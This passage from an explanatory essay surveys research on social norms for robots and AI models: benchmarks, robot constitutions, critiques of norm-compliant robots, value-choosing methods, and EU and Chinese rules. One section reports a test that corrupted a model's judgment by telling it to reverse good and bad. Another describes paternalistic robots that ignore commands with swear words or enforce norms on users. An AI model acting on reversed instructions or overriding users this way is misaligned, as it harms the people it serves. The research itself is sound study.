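| Clue from a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

For the road, the description included a marked crossing between the robot and its destination, but not the rule that the robot should use it. Descriptions like this worked almost as well as stating the rule. The planner therefore seems to have already learned many of the norms but missed the facts that made them relevant.

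However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the norm and left out everything in the picture that wasn't relevant to it. Some descriptions also contained strong hints. The one for the friend's ball included an instruction to consider whether to enter the bedroom. A robot at work has nobody to point out which of the many things in front of it matter.

The general norms came from NormBank (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a database of about 155,000 norms built with the help of paid workers in the United States. Each entry links a behaviour to a setting and often to a role or other condition. For example, drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista who is serving. Robots need this kind of detail, but when other people checked a sample of the entries, they judged only about half fully correct.

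Zhao and colleagues searched NormBank for the five entries that best fitted each scene, but didn't check separately whether those entries were relevant. The search or the database may therefore explain the poor result. The stated rule worked best, so the result doesn't show that planners can't use norms they are given.

The small trained model, NormPredictor, used the picture to suggest a norm to the planner, and its suggestion was correct in 67.3% of scenes. The planner completed the task and followed the norm in 46.0% of scenes when NormPredictor had the picture, but in only 15.8% when it didn't. The approach is promising, but NormPredictor had trained on 100 images for each of the same eleven tasks, so the experiment can't show whether it would identify norms in other tasks.

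### How far the simulation applies to real robots

The simulation was in some ways easier than real life. The planners had clear pictures with numbered objects and didn't have to control an arm or keep their balance. Each task was short, so the planners never had to remember that a particular person dislikes being disturbed. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their norms are not universal and that some overlap with formal regulations.

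The simulation may also have been unfair to the planners. They tried each scene only once under each condition, and there was no comparison with people. Several instructions gave the planner human needs, such as hunger, thirst or tiredness, but a real robot out with an older person would not need the seat.

Most of the norms concerned movement and objects, but a social robot's hardest choices are usually about what to say. A robot that puts the mop back may still tell Bob something his father wanted to keep private. The results are good evidence that these three planners often overlooked unstated norms in mid-2026, but we can infer little from them about how often a talking robot would do so in a home. Newer models may also do better.

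### Which mug?

Sometimes a robot needs an unstated norm just to understand a request. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone in a shared kitchen who asks, "Can you pass me a mug?" when one mug is clean and two contain leftover coffee. The person probably wants the clean one, because people don't normally drink from used mugs. But if everyone is clearing up after a party, the same request probably means the dirty ones.

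The SNIC (Situated Norms in Context) test appeared in February 2026. The researchers wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker in each scene meant, with nine or ten people answering each question. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object that fitted the norm received or tied for the most votes. A program then varied the objects and places to produce 9,000 cases. Nobody checked the new cases with people, so their correct answers depend on the original 51 scenes.

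GPT-4.1, the best of twelve models, chose the expected object in 57.0% of cases when given only the description, and in 59.6% when also given the scene in formal logic. Adding a list of the norms raised its score to 99.6%, and raised the average for all twelve models from about 44% to 71%. The models were fairly old or small even when the test appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

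The people did not agree much either. Even in the 51 scenes the researchers kept, only half of the answers named the expected object alone, and another third named it together with others. On a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, the highest figure for any norm was 0.215, and five of the nine were below zero. Agreement was weakest over what to tidy first in a library, where only 31% of answers named the expected object alone.

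A model that chooses the expected mug 57% of the time may therefore not be much worse than a person, although the two results aren't directly comparable because people could choose several objects. GPT-4.1's near-perfect score when the norms were listed shows that it could apply the researchers' rules, but not that everyone would accept them. In a real kitchen, a robot could ask whether the person wants a clean mug. The test didn't allow questions because Abrams and colleagues wanted to see what models could infer from the scene alone.

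### Norms between people and machines

A robot can break a norm itself, or it can encourage a person to break one. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms between people, which an AI system needs to recognise, from norms that apply to its own conversation with a user. Some norms are of both kinds, such as the Canadian norm against bringing up wealth, relationships or politics uninvited. Robin would break this norm by asking Abe about his savings, and would give bad advice by suggesting that Abe ask his neighbour about hers.

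People may also expect different behaviour from a machine, such as more deference. According to Cheng and colleagues, a norm about how to behave in a restaurant currently applies only between people, because an AI system doesn't dine there. But a robot waiter works there, so some norms that don't apply to a chatbot apply to a robot because it has a body.

To test models, the researchers generated 40 prompts for each norm, including requests for advice that tempted the model to break it. One language model then picked out the relevant norms, and another judged whether the replies violated them. The results, published in January 2026, were as follows for prompts that didn't name a country:

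| Model | Violations of norms between people | Violations of norms between people and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 5% |

Naming the country doesn't always help. It reduced Gemini's first figure to 16% but slightly raised both of Claude's. Human experts hadn't validated the judgments, and the norms came from a collection mainly about interactions between people. The figures are best treated as a demonstration of the method, especially since newer models have replaced all three that were tested.

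### Robot constitutions

If models overlook unstated norms, engineers can state some of them in advance. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of a model's prompt. The model can then check each instruction or planned action against the rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds of constitutions at Google DeepMind. People had written some, including Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and models had generated others.

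To generate rules, the researchers started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model suggested a troubling change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the photograph accordingly. The model then wrote instructions for a robot in that scene and rules to prevent harm. Some rules concerned danger, while others resembled social norms, such as "respect the privacy and property of others".

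The researchers improved many of the rules by having a model look for a case where a rule gave the wrong result and then amend the rule. Asimov's first law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery. The amended version required the robot to minimise harm.

In the main test, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether instructions were undesirable. Its answers matched people's 83.6% of the time without a constitution, 85.1% with Asimov's laws and 87.7% with the generated constitution that did best overall. The researchers also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to obey any constitution it had. Agreement then fell to 33.6% without a constitution, but only to 80.9% with the generated one.

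The constitution therefore helped a little in normal use and a great deal when someone had corrupted the model's judgment. The comparison for the corrupted model is somewhat unfair, because without a constitution it had only its reversed judgment to go by. The highest-scoring constitution was about 298,000 characters long, so few people living with a robot would read it. One with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters did nearly as well, averaging 82.3% over the two conditions against 84.3% for the long one.

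Rules also need interpretation. In a live video test, the model flagged cutting a banana as objectionable because its constitution protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana response as a failure of common sense, but the egg response as raising a moral question on which people disagree.

The test was mostly about physical danger, and the model only had to judge instructions, not plan. *NormAct* gives some idea of how a constitution might affect planning, because a general rule in a constitution is much like a broad hint. In the ball-finding task, the specific rule kept the planners out of the bedroom far more often than the hint did. A care home would therefore probably do better to tell its robot "don't enter a bedroom without permission" than "respect privacy". It should also keep a general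 rule for cases nobody has thought of.

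## Whose norms should a robot encode, and who decides?

A care home that tells its robot never to enter a bedroom without permission has chosen a norm for all its residents, some of whom might like the robot to come in and wake them. Somebody makes such choices for every social robot, even if only by keeping a default setting. Engineers have written far more about how to put norms into a robot than about whether robots should follow those norms. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, argue that this is a serious gap, because a norm can be widespread and still be harmful, pointless or unpopular.

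### The seven troubles

The table shows how each problem arises. The last column is a judgement about whether a museum or care home would have the same problem with human staff.

| Trouble | How it arises | Same with human staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm biases | Those who choose the norms overlook groups with different ones | Yes, though staff can notice an offence and apologise |
| Paternalism | Someone decides which norms are good for users, and the robot holds users to them | Yes |
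| Tyranny of the majority | Users vote, and the minority must live with norms it rejects | Partly, since staff differ and can make exceptions |
| Pluralistic ignorance | People support a norm in public that they dislike in private, because they think everyone else likes it | Yes |
| Paths of least resistance | People keep following a norm out of habit after deciding that it is wrong | Yes |
| Outdated norms | A community drops a norm, but the robot keeps following it | Less, since most staff notice |
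| Norm change caused by technology | People change their habits and expectations to suit the robot | Hardly |

Norm bias can occur even when a company consults people in good faith. Coggins and Steinert imagine a company in western Europe that asks people in the service industry how a robot receptionist should behave. Most of them are Christian or not religious, and they mention that visitors should uncover their faces when they enter a workplace. The robot therefore politely asks people to take off their sunglasses and scarves, and some Muslim women feel insulted. Coggins and Steinert themselves get another group's customs slightly wrong in this example. They write of women who wear a hijab, which covers the hair, but the request would be a problem for women who wear a niqab, which covers the face.

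The robot in this example follows a norm and makes visitors follow it too. The same is true of Coggins and Steinert's examples of paternalism, such as a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, or a medical robot that tells patients to lose weight without consulting them. A robot that never swears but still answers people who do wouldn't force anyone to do anything. Designers could therefore avoid much of the paternalism by having robots follow norms themselves but rarely enforce them. This wouldn't remove the bias, because a robot that greets men before women favours one group's norms without giving anyone an order.

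Pluralistic ignorance is harder to deal with because what people do, and sometimes what they say, is misleading evidence of what they want. Coggins and Steinert cite a study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but thought they were unusual, and drank to fit in. Suppose everyone in a care home uses first names. Most residents would prefer "Mrs Hall" or "Mr Reid", but each assumes the others enjoy the informality. A robot that learned by listening would use first names, and so might one whose designers had asked the residents at a meeting. The robot's use of first names would then make the norm look even more popular.

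Coggins and Steinert suggest focus groups in which researchers ask whether people truly endorse a norm or only think that others expect it. But someone who hides an opinion from the neighbours may also hide it in a focus group with them. It would be better to first ask each resident privately what people in the home do, what the resident thinks the others want, and what the resident wants. If most residents want to be called by their surnames but think the others prefer first names, the answers will show this, and the home can tell everyone.

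Norms can also change faster than a robot does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many Europeans gave up shaking hands within a few weeks. A robot that updates its norms has to work out whether someone who breaks one is being rude or is early to a change, like the first office workers to give up suits. Updating too slowly makes a fading norm seem more widely held than it is, while updating too quickly offends people who still hold it. Coggins and Steinert propose continually retraining robots on current material. This would help with handshakes, but it would also teach the robot any newly fashionable bad norm. Having people review the norms once a year would be slower but safer.

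The last problem can arise even when a robot behaves perfectly. Coggins and Steinert describe a robot that has a good nurse's manners but cannot give medicine or handle an emergency. Patients have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses not to leave patients alone with it for long. People may also gradually come to accept that a machine can provide care. The evidence for wider effects on manners is weaker. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of voice assistant users said they were rude to the assistants, but this doesn't show that they had become ruder to people.

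Although a mistaken norm in a robot's software may offend people in a thousand buildings, the manufacturer can correct it in all of them overnight, while a manager may need years to change a team's habits. But Coggins and Steinert point out that people may resent the correction. Staff who say they support equality may still dislike taking instructions from a robot with a female voice.

Coggins and Steinert think researchers should keep working on robots that follow norms. They recommend that roboticists learn from sociology and political theory and involve users in the design, including people from marginalised groups. Any robot that talks to people will follow some norms, so the practical question is how to choose them.

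### When developers choose by default

If nobody organises how a robot's norms are chosen, its developers choose them. For *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?* (Tanqueray and Larsson, 2023), Tanqueray spent a week observing the field's main conference, held online in 2021, and interviewed three people who develop social robots. None of the three knew of any law or guideline that might inform their designs except the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One joked that his robot had a random button because of the law, and that he didn't know what it was for.

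The developers relied mostly on one another. They shared code, took ideas from earlier conference papers and tested robots on their colleagues, partly because the pandemic kept them away from other people. When they entered an unfamiliar field, they turned to its institutions. One team that wanted to bring robots to children in hospital asked the medical staff what was needed, then showed them a prototype, and also asked children what they thought. Tanqueray and Larsson worry that developers who work this way will reproduce the outlook of powerful institutions. For example, a hospital may want a robot that keeps children calm and cooperative, even when a child might prefer one that helps her complain.

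Some developers at the conference wanted to challenge existing norms. One team had programmed a robot to answer abuse with arguments or aggression instead of a stock refusal, to question gender norms. Many people would sympathise with the aim, but here too the developers chose the norm for everyone who would meet the robot. The interviewees were aware of this problem. One said developers cannot help building their own view of society into a robot, and another wanted more lawyers in the discussion. Tanqueray and Larsson acknowledge that three interviews and one conference can't show how common any of this is.

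### Methods for choosing values

Value sensitive design is an established method for building into a technology the values of the people it affects. *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics* (Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel, 2023) starts from the point that robots already contain values. The makers of Pepper wanted it to be safe, affordable and pleasant to look at, so they gave it rounded edges, few components and large, manga-like eyes. Nobody knows how far these values match the ones Pepper's users care about most.

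Schmiedel and colleagues divide the work into three stages, which they call waves. Designers first identify the values of everyone the robot will affect, then turn these into requirements and build the robot, and finally test it with the same groups. The test can fail for three reasons. Suppose residents dislike how a care robot talks to them. The designers may have chosen the wrong value, if they aimed for warmth and the residents wanted privacy. They may have chosen the right value but the wrong requirement, if they thought warmth meant using first names. Or the requirement may be right but the software poor, so that the robot says a kind sentence too fast to follow. The designers have to return to a different step in each case.

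The method is less helpful when groups disagree. Schmiedel and colleagues give the example of patients who care most about compassion and medical staff who emphasise efficiency. They want designers to resolve such tensions before building the robot, but they don't specify whose value should take priority. They also recommend the method largely because it should help people accept robots, and people may accept a robot for bad reasons, such as that it flatters them.

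Fischer and colleagues criticise value sensitive design for not clearly separating ethical values from usefulness. Their alternative, Integrative Social Robotics, is the method behind their maxim that robots may only do what humans should but cannot do. Experts from every relevant discipline take part throughout. The team considers each interaction from the point of view of both participants and of society, because a robot that satisfies its user may still conflict with norms that matter to other people.

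Fischer and colleagues tried a light version of the method on a robot for a Danish care home. The robot was meant to bring residents water, since dehydration is common in old age. But after a day and night of observation, interviews and workshops, the team learned that none of the residents drank water and that few could have drunk from a plain glass. The team decided that the robot would instead serve coffee in the common room, to encourage residents to sit together. They made this change through ordinary user-centred design, before they brought in the outside experts.

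One of the experts, a philosopher, pointed out that care is a relationship that carers and residents build up through small tasks such as help with meals or getting out of bed. On this view, a robot that walks a resident to lunch saves the carer some time but may take away a daily chance to talk. Another expert, a designer, noticed that the robot would turn its back on the people it served, because the drinks tray was on its back. A tray in front would have blocked a sensor, and a second sensor cost about €5,000, so a question of manners was in effect decided on cost. The method's main drawbacks are that it needs a large team for the whole project and that it gives experts a lot of influence, which can lead to paternalism.

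A small team can use the HRI Value Compass, a free web tool that Abbo and colleagues published in 2025. They started with the list of values in their review of 43 publications, selected from 2,079 records in four databases. Two focus groups of experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology then checked the list. Abbo and colleagues built the tool from the results and evaluated it in a pilot study.

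The first list paired each value with ways a robot might promote or threaten it. Under kindness, for instance, a robot can set a good example, but it can also give people practice in mistreating others. Under equality, it should treat everyone alike, but it may exclude people who can't afford it. A designer can use such a list to catch something she would have missed, but she can't use it to decide what to do when two values conflict. And because researchers and ethicists compiled the list, a care home that used it would still need to ask its residents what they value.

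### Deliberation and voting

*Measuring moral acceptability in E-deliberation* (Verdiesen, Dignum and Van den Hoven, 2018) describes Massive Open Online Deliberation (MOOD), a method designed for large groups to make public policy choices, such as whether to ban polluting vehicles from a city centre. Participants name the values that each option promotes or harms, explain what they mean by those values, rank the options again and discuss why their rankings have changed. Dignum and colleagues suggest using MOOD to choose values for robots.

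The prototype counts the votes by the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs. Suppose that 100 visitors rank three ways in which a museum's robot could greet people:

| Visitors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Handshake | Nod | Bow |
| 35 | Bow | Nod | Handshake |
| 25 | Nod | Bow | Handshake |

The handshake has the most first choices and would win an ordinary vote. But 60 visitors prefer a nod to a handshake, and 65 prefer a nod to a bow, so the Schulze method chooses the nod. This protects the 60 visitors who like the handshake least. The method can't protect a minority from a true majority, though. If 51 visitors had put the handshake first, it would have won under either method, however much the other 49 disliked being touched.

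MOOD therefore adds a second measure, in which participants answer seven questions about each option, such as whether someone would suffer emotionally, be treated differently from others or be denied their rights. The platform shows the average answers beside the vote. Verdiesen and colleagues took the questions from a psychological questionnaire and reworded them because student testers found them hard to understand. They did not check that the new version still measured the same thing. The questions cover harm, fairness and authority but not privacy, which any group choosing norms for a companion robot would have to add.

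### Why agreement is not enough

Verdiesen and colleagues distinguish social acceptance, which is a fact about what people prefer, from moral acceptability, which is an ethical judgement. Their second measure, an average of the participants' moral opinions, doesn't fully capture this distinction because it is also a fact about the participants. It can reveal that people like an option but consider it unfair, but an option that reflects a prejudice everyone shares will do well on both measures. Coggins and Steinert point out that most white Americans once supported racial segregation and would probably have voted to keep it.

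Verdiesen and colleagues also hope to draw on the wisdom of the crowd, and cite a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet that shows when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose that 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and that each of them independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each person's chance is 40%. So if a shared bias makes each person more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer. People who grew up with the same norms are also unlikely to judge them independently.

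Who takes part also matters. Verdiesen and colleagues mention Colombia's 2016 referendum on a peace agreement, in which city voters, whom the war had affected much less, outvoted the rural people who had suffered most. In a care home, relatives and staff could easily outvote the residents on how much the robot should report.

Agreement can settle a convention, such as whether a nod means yes, because all that matters is what people expect. A moral norm also needs a justification that holds for the people who lose by it. Abbo and colleagues draw on contractualism, a family of ethical theories. In its best-known version, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a principle is justified only if no one could reasonably reject it. If 90 of a home's 100 residents wanted the robot to announce at breakfast who had missed their pills, because it would make everyone more careful, a man who didn't want his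 neighbours to know about his heart condition could still reasonably reject the idea, despite the majority's support.

### What law and standards already settle

The law has already fixed some norms. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation or deception, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions, for instance from their faces or voices, in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot tutor therefore may not infer boredom from a pupil's face. The ban on inferring emotions protects staff in care homes and museums, but not residents or visitors.

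Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as grading pupils, they will now apply from December 2027. The Act leaves most everyday choices open. A robot that nags a resident about his lunch or praises a bad poem is very unlikely to cause harm significant enough to fall under the ban on manipulation.

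China has regulated companionship more directly. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reports. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the main rules for providers are these:

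- They must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their relationships with people suffer, or design a service to replace social contact.
- They may not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer other such services to children under 14.
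- They must give older users guidance on healthy use and respond promptly when they ask for help.
- They must step in when a user's life is in danger, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- They must let users leave easily, and may not keep them talking once they ask to stop.

These rules settle several questions that designers elsewhere have to answer for themselves, including whether a companion may keep a suicidal user's secret. They cover services in any format, so they probably apply to a companion robot's conversation. Customer service, education and question answering are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A tutor that only drills fractions is therefore exempt, but the rules may cover one that a child confides in every afternoon. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to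 stop the service.

The industry is also trying to set its own limits. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative on companion humanoids in July 2026, days after UBTech launched a very lifelike model. UBTech had more than 13,000 advance orders and stated that its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". But a robot's role also depends on how it talks and what its owners come to expect, not just on what the company announces.

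Technical standards are mostly voluntary and deal with how to choose norms rather than which ones to choose. BS 8611, published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a British guide to identifying ethical hazards, such as deception or over-reliance, much as designers identify physical ones. IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by an international engineers' association, sets out a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning them into requirements. IEEE 7001, from the same year, describes testable levels of transparency. A company could follow all three and still choose norms that many users dislike. At the conference that Tanqueray observed, a team of roboticists argued that the original BS 8611 fitted neither their working practices nor users' idea of an ethical robot.

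### Choosing norms for a museum guide

Suppose a museum in the European Union wants a robot guide for visitors from many countries. Its staff could consult the HRI Value Compass, but Abbo and colleagues did not design it for museums, so the museum would have to add its own concerns, such as respect for the people whose history it displays. The museum could then sort the robot's norms by who should decide them.

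Some norms should not be decided by vote. The robot must not pretend to be human, state falsehoods about the exhibits or serve people differently based on where they seem to come from. The law requires some of this, and the rest follows from the museum's duties to its visitors. Even if most visitors preferred a guide that answered men first, the museum should refuse to provide one.

For conventions, the museum can ask visitors and look for the option that bothers people least. A nod from a little distance suits both people who would shake hands and people who avoid touching strangers. The robot should not guess a visitor's culture from her face or clothes, since it would often be wrong and might insult her even when right. It can instead show languages on its screen and use the ordinary polite forms of the one she picks. This will miss some differences in what people expect, because a Spanish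 speaker may come from Madrid or Lima, but a visitor can correct a wrong language more easily than a wrong assumption about her religion.

The hardest norms to settle concern objects that matter much more to some people than to others. Suppose a museum displays a ceremonial mask, and the community it came from says it should not be explained to outsiders. Most visitors would probably like the explanation, and they far outnumber the community, so a vote would favour giving it. The museum should give more weight to the community, which has more to lose. But it should speak to more than one representative, and to some people in private, because some members may disagree with the norm but not say so publicly. If the museum withholds the explanation, the robot should tell visitors that the community requested this, rather than dishonestly claim that nobody knows what the mask was for.

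The robot also needs norms for dealing with visitors who break the museum's rules. It can ask every visitor who touches an exhibit to stop, in the same words, because the damage is the same whoever does it. It should not comment on how visitors dress, pray or speak to their children. If a dispute arises, the robot should call an attendant, who can listen to an explanation and make an exception.

Somebody at the museum has to be answerable for the result. The museum could publish the robot's norms with the reasons for them, name the person who approved them and let visitors complain in their own language. Before opening day, it should test the robot with visitors who had no part in choosing the norms, including some who speak none of its languages. It should then review the norms every year and look separately at complaints from small groups. If four of a month's six visitors from one country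 were offended, an average over thousands of visitors would hide it.
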